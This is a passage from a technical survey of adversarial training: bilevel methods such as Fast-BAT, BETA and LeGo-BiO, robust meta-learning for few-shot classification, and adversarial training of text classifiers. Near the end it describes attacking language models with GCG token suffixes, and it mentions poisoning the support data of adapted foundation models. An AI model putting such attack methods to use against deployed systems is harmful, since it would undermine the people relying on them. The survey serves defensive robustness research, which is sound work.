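δ* = the δ in S that maximises (δ − z) · g − ‖δ − z‖² / (2α)

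Here z is the starting perturbation, g is the gradient of A with respect to the perturbation at z, and α sets how far the attack may move. The penalty ensures that there is only one best answer. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* relies on a similar property to make implicit gradients computable. The solution is a single gradient step followed by the usual projection:

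δ* = Π(z + αg)

At ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set α to 5000/255, or about 19.6. Starting from z = 0, a pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves by 5/255. A pixel with a slope of 0.002 would move by 10/255, but the projection limits it to 8/255.

The first pixel is free to move, so its implicit gradient is α ∂g/∂θ, while the second stays at its limit and has an implicit gradient of zero. The response term is therefore the sum, over the free pixels only, of α times the slope of the training loss times ∂g/∂θ. For FGSM-RS, the sign makes the implicit gradient zero for the free pixels too, so the full gradient reduces to the direct term.

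One training step of Fast-BAT goes as follows:

1. Find z with one gradient step, without taking the sign.
2. Compute g at z, move by αg and project.
3. Compute the direct term and the response term on the attacked image, and update the weights with a separate learning rate for each.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with each method, chose the best checkpoint and averaged ten runs:

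| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| GradAlign | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 20.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT is the most robust of the fast methods at both limits, and at 16/255 it has much higher clean accuracy than FGSM-RS or GradAlign. Seven-step PGD training is more robust but takes six times as long. On ImageNet at 2/255, Fast-BAT was 1.2 points more accurate than FGSM-RS under PGD attack and 0.7 points less accurate on clean images.

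The response term may not be the reason for these gains, because Fast-BAT gives it very little weight. The full gradient would use the same learning rate for both terms, but at 8/255 Zhang and colleagues use a rate for the response term about 200 times smaller than the direct term's. They chose a separate rate to control the error from estimating two linked derivatives on the same batch. Their sensitivity tests changed this rate together with the attack step size α, so the tests do not isolate the term's effect.

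The starting point z matters. At 16/255, Fast-BAT with a uniformly random z suffered catastrophic overfitting, and its clean accuracy was 43.42%. That run included the response term, so the term alone does not prevent the collapse. With a sign step for z, clean accuracy was 75.30%, but accuracy under PGD was 19.42%, against 27.69% for the recommended start. Part of the benefit may come simply from using raw gradients, which also improved ten-step PGD training in *Rethinking PGD Attack*.

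Zhang and colleagues also simplified the method by treating the second derivatives of the attack's objective with respect to the image as zero. This is plausible because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and the experiments support it. Keeping the second derivatives raised accuracy under PGD from 48.83% to 49.13% and increased the time per epoch from 61 to 83 seconds.

### Raising the loss without causing an error

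Fast-BAT changes how training accounts for the attack. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that the attack's goal should change as well. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Adversarial training would be such a game if the attack maximised the classification error and training minimised it. But this error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it gives no useful gradient, and in practice both sides use the cross-entropy instead.

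The cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error. Lowering it therefore helps the classifier by limiting the error, but raising it may not help the attacker, because the error need not rise with its upper bound.

Suppose there are ten classes and an attacker can reach either of two outcomes. In the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks the first outcome and so fails to cause a misclassification.

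Robey and colleagues also give an example in which the attacker finds the exact maximum. A linear classifier with three classes gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has scores 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack maximises | Attacked input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
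| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Right |
| Margin of one wrong class | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget to lower the correct class's score. The other attack uses part of its budget to raise one rival class's score, which is enough to change the prediction. This problem arises only with three or more classes. With two, the cross-entropy depends only on the wrong class's margin over the correct one, so maximising the cross-entropy also maximises that margin.

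Their replacement is BETA, short for "best targeted attack". For each wrong class j, it maximises the negative margin, which is the score of class j minus the score of the correct class:

Mⱼ = f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ

BETA then keeps the perturbation with the largest result. If any Mⱼ is positive, the classifier is wrong. If the largest possible value is negative, no allowed perturbation fools the classifier. Exactly maximising the margin therefore also maximises the error. On a deep network, BETA still has to search by gradient steps, so it can miss the best attack, as PGD can.

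In BETA training, the classifier then minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen perturbation. The update uses only the direct term of the gradient, which treats the perturbation as fixed. Danskin's theorem does not justify this, because the attack's objective A now differs from the classifier's loss L. Robey and colleagues' guarantee applies to the solution of the bilevel problem, not to the individual steps towards it. Omitting the indirect term may do little harm in practice if most pixels end up at their limits.

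BETA also keeps only the best of its perturbations, even if attacks on two classes are almost equally good. An appendix proposes a smoother version that trains on all of them, with weights that grow with each attack's margin. Like DDi, this version uses several attacks per image, but it weights their losses by margin instead of looking for a safe direction.

### What BETA training achieves

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the last checkpoint with the best one, which they chose on held-out images. APGD, from AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

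| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

PGD training shows robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy falls by 6.5 points between the best and last checkpoints when measured with 40-step PGD, but by only 1.7 points when measured with APGD. BETA training loses half a point or less under either attack. At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training is no more robust than ten-step PGD training, but its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher.

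Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to attacks that maximise the cross-entropy. Their results fit that explanation, but BETA also attacks every wrong class in turn, so it takes far more gradient steps than PGD and produces more varied attacks, which could also explain the results. A control that attacked each wrong class using the cross-entropy would separate these explanations.

When used only to test models, BETA is almost as strong as AutoAttack. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under BETA, run for 30 steps from a single start, was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA took about a fifth of the time on average. AutoAttack's own targeted component, also run for 30 steps, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine models, so the result supports targeted attacks in general more than BETA in particular.

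The extra attacks make training slow. With ten classes and ten steps, BETA needs about 90 attack gradients per image, compared with ten for PGD training. With 100 classes it would need about 990. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), argues for the method again but calls its robustness on CIFAR-10 only competitive.

### LeGo-BiO: probing an attack from outside

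Fast-BAT needs a formula for the attack, and BETA needs the classifier's scores and gradients. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, consider a defender who has neither the attack's objective nor its code. An outside program receives the current weights and returns perturbations. Their method, LeGo-BiO, estimates the response term by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the attack:

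1. Ask for the attack at the previous weights.
2. Change only weight j to its current value, and ask for the attack again.
3. Divide the change in the perturbation by the change in the weight. This estimates how the attack responds to weight j.
4. Multiply by the slope of the training loss with respect to the perturbation, add the direct term and update weight j.

In the example with loss θ − 2δ, suppose θ moves from 0.6 to 0.5. The attack returns δ = 0.6 and then δ = 0.5, so the estimated response of δ to θ is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. This gives the correct full gradient, 1 − 2 × 1 = −1.

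Changing all the weights at once would need only one extra attack but measure only their combined effect along one direction. Another shortcut is to estimate the whole gradient from differences in the training loss, but Qiu and colleagues avoid this because the defender can compute the loss gradients exactly and only the attack's response is unknown.

The method is slow for large networks because one pass over all the weights takes one attack per weight plus one. Qiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has 11,172,170 weights, so a single pass would take 31 hours even if an attack on a batch took a hundredth of a second. They recommend the method for problems with a moderate number of variables. For large networks they suggest updating a small random sample of weights, but they leave the analysis of that version to future work. It is therefore unclear how they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier.

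They trained and tested at ε = 10/255, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts for the test:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 73.34% | 32.56% |
| GradAlign | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |

LeGo-BiO matches Fast-BAT without access to the attack's objective. But the hidden attack was ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, the same loss that the classifier minimised. In this min-max case, the response term should be close to zero if the attack is strong. The method's theory also assumes a smooth response, but if the attack used the usual sign steps, its response would be zero for most small weight changes and occasionally jump. The comparison omits the natural baseline, which is training on the same PGD attack with the direct term alone. The three rivals also used a constant learning rate, while LeGo-BiO's rose to 2.0 and fell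 again. The experiment is therefore only a weak test of whether estimating the response helps, and it doesn't cover attacks with a different goal.

### FGSM-PCO: mixing old and new attacks

Some researchers use "bilevel" for any problem with one optimisation inside another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, do so for a method whose attack and classifier share the same loss and which has no response term. They see catastrophic overfitting as a collapse of the inner problem, when FGSM stops finding harmful changes and training has nothing else to fall back on. Their method, FGSM-PCO, keeps each image's attacked version from the previous epoch as a fallback:

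1. Start from the old attacked image and compute a new FGSM step of size ε.
2. Measure p, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class after this step.
3. Mix the old attacked image, with weight p, and a version with the new step doubled, with weight 1 − p. Train on the mixture.

The mixture equals the old attacked image plus 2(1 − p) times the new step. If p is 0.5, the classifier trains on a full step. If p is 0.9, the new attack has mostly failed, and only a fifth of the step remains. FGSM-PCO therefore adapts the step length, as SORA does, but sets it for each image from the classifier's confidence instead of the curvature of the loss. An extra loss term penalises, among other things, differences between the predictions on the old and new attacked images.

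Wang and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 ten times with each method. FGSM-RS collapsed in all ten runs, the momentum version of FGSM-PGI in six and FGSM-PCO in none. Two networks that had collapsed under other methods also recovered when trained further with FGSM-PCO. Storing the old attacked images for the whole training set takes memory, though a third less than the momentum version of FGSM-PGI needs. Wang and colleagues expect the mixing rule to work less well with very many classes, where confidence in the correct class is a poorer guide.

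### Why the min-max form remains the default

The min-max form needs one loss and only the direct term. Fast-BAT and LeGo-BiO use extra computation to calculate the response term, and BETA uses it to attack every wrong class.

The extra computation in bilevel training brings little gain when the training conditions match. Ten-step BETA training and PGD training differ by 0.04 points under APGD once both use early stopping, and early stopping takes far less computation than BETA. Fast-BAT is a good option when time is short, but PGD training beats it under AutoAttack at both limits. Small differences in set-up can produce gains of a similar size, so the *FastAT Benchmark* holds the architecture, schedule, optimiser and data augmentation fixed across more than twenty fast methods and forbids extra data.

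The bilevel form has a clearer use when the attacker's goal differs from the classifier's, such as making a detector report an object that is not there. Even then, training without the response term can work, as it did for MAT against targeted patches. An experiment that justifies the extra computation would need to use an attack with a different goal and compare training with and without the response term, keeping everything else the same.

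## Meta-learning the classifier for few-shot tasks

PGD training needs thousands of labelled images per class. Some classifiers have to learn new classes from only a handful of images. For example, a face recognition system may get a few photographs of each new person. Meta-learning can move most of the training to an earlier stage, on other classes. MAT used meta-learning to find good starting points for attacks. Other work uses it to find good starting weights for the classifier, so that training on a few examples of a new task is enough to make it robust.

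### MAML and its two loops

A few-shot task has support data, the labelled examples from which the classifier learns the task, and query data, further examples of the same classes used to test how well it learned. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the support data are one image from each of five classes. Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark, has 100 classes, and researchers usually train on tasks drawn from 64 of them and test on tasks drawn from 20 others.

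Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed in 2017, looks for starting weights θ that adapt well to any such task. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw several tasks.
2. For each task, start from θ and take a few gradient steps on the support data. With one step of size α, the adapted weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; support).
3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights on the query data.
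4. Update θ to reduce the average query loss over the tasks.

The gradient in step 4 passes back through the adaptation in step 2, which requires second derivatives of the support loss. (REPTILE avoids these.)

In meta-learning, "inner loop" means the adaptation of the weights in step 2 and "outer loop" means the meta-update in step 4, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the inner loop is the search for an attack. A robust version of MAML needs both inner loops, so the attack search becomes a third loop. It can run during adaptation, on the support data, or after it, on the query data with the adapted weights held fixed.

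### Attacks in both loops

*Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses attacks in both the inner and outer loops. Its method, ADML, makes FGSM versions of the support and query images and adapts two copies of the weights, one on clean support images and one on attacked ones. For the meta-update, ADML tests the copy adapted to clean images on attacked queries, and the copy adapted to attacked images on clean queries. The starting weights therefore have to suit both clean and attacked images, whichever kind the classifier adapts to.

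They compared ADML with ordinary MAML and with a simpler mixture, which uses clean and attacked images together in both loops. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks with FGSM attacks, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clean support, clean query | Clean support, attacked query | Attacked support, clean query | Attacked support, attacked query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.45% | 36.65% | 41.49% | 45.46% |
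| Mixture in both loops | 57.13% | 41.65% | 43.21% | 52.07% |
| ADML | 59.38% | 57.03% | 58.06% | 55.27% |

ADML loses only about two points of accuracy when the attacker changes the queries, but the test is weak because it uses only FGSM. One reason to doubt this test is that the classifiers in the first two rows, after adapting to attacked support images, classify attacked queries correctly more often than clean ones. They may have learned to predict the class from the FGSM perturbation, as in the backdoor account of catastrophic overfitting.

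*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2020) reports a much lower accuracy for ADML under a stronger test. Its reimplementation of ADML, attacked with 20-step PGD at 8/255, scored 18.49% on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, while ordinary MAML scored 0.03%.

### Attacks on the query data only

Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarial querying, which adapts to clean support data and attacks only the queries. Its objective is Mądry's with an adaptation step inside it:

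min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(A(θ, support), x + δ, y) ]

Each training step adapts the classifier to the clean support images to get the weights A(θ, support), runs PGD on the query images against those weights, and updates θ on the attacked queries. The method works with any adaptation rule whose result is differentiable in θ.

They trained MAML in several ways on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet to see whether attacks on the support data add anything. The last column shows results with adversarial training on the support data at test time as well.

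| Images attacked in training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.25% | 0.03% | 1.55% |
| Query | 33.45% | 23.07% | 23.29% |
| Query and support | 29.98% | 22.55% | 23.03% |
| Both, crossed (ADML) | 47.75% | 18.49% | 20.23% |

Attacking the support data as well slightly lowered both accuracies. Adversarial adaptation did not make a cleanly trained MAML robust, so the robustness has to come from the meta-training. That meta-training greatly lowers clean accuracy, though less so with ADML.

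Training with attacks on the support data can also make the network depend on such attacks when it later adapts to a new task. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, the network trained with both kinds of attack scored 95.65% under PGD after adversarial adaptation but 77.73% after clean adaptation. The latter is below the 82.28% of a network that never trained on attacks.

In one contrary result, from the appendices to *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, attacking both loops on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet gave 19.07% accuracy under PGD, against 17.9% for attacking queries alone. But the clean accuracies were 22.39% and 21.42% respectively, and guessing among five classes gives 20%. Neither network had learned much, so the comparison is weak evidence about where to put the attack.

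### Which loop needs the attack

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, studied the same question by giving the attacked loss a separate weight in each loop, where a weight of zero removes the attack from that loop. They trained on 5-way 1-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks with ten-step PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the limit that Goldblum's group used. Attacking only the meta-update gave nearly the same robust accuracy as attacking both loops at every test limit up to 10/255.

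They also tried adversarial adaptation at test time on the network trained with attacks only in the meta-update. Robust accuracy rose from 22.9% to 23.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 40.9% to 39.6%, so the small gain in robustness hardly justifies running an attack on every new task.

Their version keeps the clean query loss and adds the attacked loss with a weight of 0.2. Adversarial querying is the special case that drops the clean loss altogether. They compared the two, along with two cheaper variants:

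| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| Clean and attacked queries | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| Same, adapting only the last layer | 37.46% | 22.7% | 36 |
| Same, FGSM instead of PGD | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |

Keeping the clean loss raises clean accuracy by 11 points and lowers robust accuracy by two. Most of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from training on attacked queries alone, and a user can choose how much of it to accept. The FGSM variant needs almost no more compute than ordinary MAML. It is not surprising that it works at 2/255, because single-step training on CIFAR-10 also works at small limits. Wang and colleagues did not show that it works at 8/255, where catastrophic overfitting is a greater risk, and did not test with AutoAttack.

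### Why attacking the meta-update can be enough

The query loss after adaptation estimates performance on future images of the task. If the attacker will change those images but not the support data, meta-training should minimise the query loss on attacked images. The gradient of this loss passes through adaptation on the clean support data, so the meta-update can move the starting weights towards values that are robust once adapted.

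A toy problem with one weight shows how meta-training on attacked queries can make a model robust even though it adapts only to clean data. Suppose each task has a number c, the clean loss (w − c)²/2 is lowest at w = c, and the attacked loss is lowest at w = c/2. One adaptation step on the clean loss, with a step size of 0.5, moves the weight halfway from its starting value to c. From a starting weight of 0, the step lands on c/2, the robust optimum, for every task. Meta-training on attacked queries would find this starting weight.

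Robust training without the adaptation step would choose a different weight. For two tasks with c = 2 and c = 4, the robust optima are 1 and 2, and the best compromise is 1.5. Clean adaptation then moves the weight to 1.75 for the first task and 2.75 for the second, each 0.75 above that task's robust optimum.

The argument depends on adaptation taking few steps. In the toy problem, a second step from the good starting point moves the weight to 0.75c, and further steps approach c, where the model is no longer robust. In real networks, freezing the feature-extraction layers and adapting only the last layer can limit this drift. Goldblum and colleagues found that doing so raised the accuracy of adversarially queried MAML from 33.45% to 40.06% on clean images and from 23.07% to 25.15% under PGD. In the 1-shot experiment above, the same change lowered both accuracies, so the benefit may depend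 on the number of support images or the strength of the attack.

Their best results came from R2-D2, which also freezes the feature layers and fits the last layer with a formula from ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, it reached 57.87% clean accuracy and 31.52% under PGD with adversarial querying, compared with 73.02% and 0.00% without adversarial querying. Giving PGD twenty random restarts lowered the robust accuracy only to 30.31%.

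Leaving the support data unperturbed halves the number of attacks during training, and no attacks are needed when a new task arrives. Training is still considerably slower. According to the appendices, an epoch of adversarial querying took 2.7 times as long as clean meta-learning for R2-D2, and 4.7 times as long for MetaOptNet, which fits its last layer with a support vector machine.

### Is the meta-learning necessary?

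A simpler method is to run PGD training on all the training classes at once, freeze the feature layers and fit a new last layer to each task. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with the R2-D2 network and got 39.13% clean accuracy and 25.33% accuracy under PGD, both well below adversarial querying.

*A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion. It combines the same kind of PGD training with a calibrated nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest. On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, this method beat adversarial querying under 20-step PGD and at least matched it on clean images. The first comparison may have favoured meta-learning because of how the last layer was fitted to features that had never been trained for it. Adapting the last layer well seems to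 matter at least as much as meta-learning the layers beneath it.

*Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (2022) reports an even faster method, which takes 1.69 times as long as standard training and trains on no attacks. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS, it improved accuracy by 60.55 points under PGD and 62.05 under AutoAttack. Adversarially queried R2-D2 reached only 32.33% under PGD on such tasks. Nearly doubling that figure without any adversarial training would be remarkable, and the gain should not normally be larger under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. An attack designed for this defence would be a better test.

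### Learned weight optimisers

Meta-learning can also replace the rule that updates the weights. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) trains a small recurrent network (an LSTM) to use in place of an optimiser such as Adam. The LSTM receives the gradient of each classifier weight and returns the update, with a separate memory for each weight. During meta-training, the classifier trains on clean and attacked images, and the LSTM learns updates that lower the combined loss on both. The LSTM then trains a new classifier on clean images, in the hope that its updates will still favour robust weights.

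If the optimiser could be transferred successfully, one round of meta-training would save the seven attack steps per batch in every later run. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the transferred optimiser reached an adversarial loss similar to or lower than Adam's, though the differences were small with PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

The evidence is thin because the classifiers were tiny, the longest runs lasted 1,000 steps, and Serban and colleagues plotted losses instead of reporting robust accuracy. Their description of the crucial experiment is also inconsistent. The new classifiers train only on clean data according to the text, on both clean and adversarial data according to a figure caption, and on adversarial data alone if the stated value of the mixing parameter is right. They acknowledge that learned optimisers do not carry over to other activation functions or to very different architectures.

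Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, ran a clearer experiment on an easier problem, resisting random noise. They meta-trained an optimiser to train CIFAR-10 classifiers on clean images only, with the goal of lowering the loss on noisy validation images. At the noise level used in meta-training, its classifiers did better than even those that Adam had trained on noisy images. At higher noise levels, Adam with noisy training images did better. For other corruptions, such as blur and fog, adding corrupted images to the training data helped far more than changing the optimiser. Random noise is much easier to resist than an attack, so these results do not show that an optimiser can replace adversarial training.

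### Recent work: adapting without changing the weights

Large pretrained models can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. The examples act as support data. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, pretrained transformers on many tasks with clean examples and an attacked query. Adversarial querying also attacks only the query.

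The theory covers two-class tasks with Gaussian data and transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Kumano proved that with enough layers, the robust error on a new task approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/N, for T pretraining tasks and N examples per task. Clean pretraining generally leaves a gap that more data cannot remove.

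The best clean classifier and the best robust classifier weight the same features differently. Suppose two coordinates both have a mean of 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The best clean classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives the weights (1, 4). The robust one first adds τ to each variance, where τ grows with the length of the attack. For an attack of length 0.94, τ is 1 and the weights are (0.5, 0.8). Without an attack, the clean classifier is right 98.7% of the time and the robust one 97.9%. With the attack, they are right 69.0% and 73.9% of the time. Clean pretraining teaches the transformer to build the clean classifier from its examples, so more examples only bring it closer to that classifier, not to the robust one.

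Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks and tested them on unseen classes:

| Data | Clean pretraining, clean | Clean pretraining, attacked | Adversarial pretraining, clean | Adversarial pretraining, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% | 27.6% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% | 23.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The theory assumes that all tasks share the same mean and variances up to a rotation. Nobody has tried the method at the scale of a modern foundation model.

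Attacked support data can help when the pretraining was clean. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models for tabular data and replaced examples in their input with attacked versions that kept the correct labels. On a credit-scoring data set, this raised the share of positive cases that TabPFNv2 still recognised under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%. Adversarial fine-tuning of the weights reached only 12.0%, but it used a learning rate of one millionth, so it may hardly have changed the model. The input also held up to 10,000 examples, far more than in a few-shot task.

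*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adapts only the prompts of models that link images and text. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) applies MAML to radio-signal classifiers and treats different attacks as the tasks, so that a classifier can adapt to a new attack from a few examples.

All the query-only methods assume that the support data are trustworthy. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack that uses PGD to alter the support images rather than the queries. The adapted classifier then fails on clean queries, even if only a small fraction of the support set is poisoned. Adversarial querying never trains against such changes, and adding this protection is not easy. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) found that accuracy can depend heavily on which images are used as support, and that adversarial training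 against bad choices usually converged in training but did not solve the problem on new tasks.

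## Text classifiers

Attacks on images rely on small changes to pixel values, which have no equivalent for the words given to a text classifier such as a spam filter. The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of several hundred numbers for each one. The loss has a gradient with respect to these vectors, but moving a vector along its gradient almost never produces the vector of another token.

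The inner loop can therefore either perturb the embedding vectors, which takes no more compute than PGD on images but produces attacks that nobody could type, or search over real tokens, which takes far more compute.

In one common threat model for text, which *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines formally, each word has a set of k synonyms, and the attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms from their sets. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion. Other threat models let the attacker add tokens to the text.

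### Perturbing the word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, took the first option. They joined all the word vectors of a text into one long vector s and took a single step:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛL

The attack moves the word vectors by a step of fixed Euclidean length ε along the gradient instead of its sign. Training minimises the loss on the clean text plus the loss on the perturbed vectors. Training could make the word vectors so long that a step of length ε no longer matters, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled them to a fixed average size.

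They also tried virtual adversarial training, whose attack needs no label, like the one in TRADES, so the model can also train on unlabelled text. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, the error rates on clean text were:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7.39% |
| Random noise | 7.20% |
| Random noise, with unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
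| Virtual adversarial, with unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

Part of the gain came from better word vectors. After clean training, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the two appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was the 19th-nearest. But on Rotten Tomatoes, which has few labelled examples and very short texts, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%.

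Miyato and colleagues proposed the method to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence, because an attacker can change the words but not the vectors inside the model.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, extended the idea to several steps and to large pretrained language models. For each batch, FreeLB does the following:

1. Start from a small random perturbation of the word vectors.
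2. Run the model and compute two gradients in one pass, for the weights and for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total. Move the perturbation a fixed distance along its own gradient and project it back into the allowed set.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the weights once with the total.

Unlike free adversarial training, FreeLB holds the weights fixed until the attack ends. It trains on every point along the attack's path except the last, whereas PGD training uses only the last. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts off for all K steps. Otherwise each step would attack a different network.

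The reported gains are again in clean accuracy. On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa model had scored 88.5, and an ensemble of seven such models trained with FreeLB scored 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in the space of word vectors, using 2,000-step PGD to find the largest rise in loss near each text. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00014 after FreeLB, 0.00061 after clean training and 0.0128 after PGD training. Their argument that an attacker who can move vectors freely is strictly stronger than one who can only change words holds only if the limit on the perturbation is large enough to include a change of word, which it may not be. In Miyato's cleanly trained model, the nearest word to "great" was at a cosine distance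 of 0.244. Replacing "great" with that word in a 20-word sentence whose vectors all have the same length would change the input by about 16% of its norm, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a limit of 1% in one of their checks.

### Searching over tokens

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers against attacks made of real tokens. The 2025 version of their study covers ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and several newer Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples for each of six tasks, including spotting spam and judging film reviews.

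The attacker may add ten tokens to the end of the text. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, tests a batch of them on the model and keeps the best. Each iteration here tests 128 candidates. By Howe's estimate a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, so one iteration takes up to 131 forward passes' worth of compute, against three for a PGD step. (The true figure is lower if the model reuses its computation on the unchanged part of the text.)

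With attacks this expensive, a fresh one for every training example is out of reach for large models. Howe and colleagues keep old attacks in a pool instead. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model, and add the results to the pool.
2. Assemble 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are clean.
3. Train on these 1,000 examples.

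From the fourth round on, 800 of the 1,000 examples are attacked texts, and using the pool takes a quarter of the attack searches that generating all 800 afresh would. Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, the sampling favours recent attacks and those with a high loss. It ranks the texts by each measure and averages the two ranks, and the sampling weight halves about every 140 places down. GCG runs for more iterations as training goes on, rising from 8 to 64, because weak attacks soon stop working against a robust model. The smallest model trains for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep total compute similar.

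Like MAT and fictitious play, this method trains on attacks from earlier in the run, but each stored attack is specific to one text. Some stored attacks no longer fool the current model, and the method partly compensates by preferring high-loss texts.

Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the model to misclassify. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut this rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas PGD training on images usually lowers clean accuracy. This may be because the attack adds to the original text without changing it.

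### Does a bigger model help?

Making a model larger does not, on its own, reliably defend it against attacks. On film reviews, a ten-iteration attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

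*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar split in models that generate text. Increasing Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights protected them well against attacks that need a lot of compute, such as GCG, but hardly at all against one that needs little.

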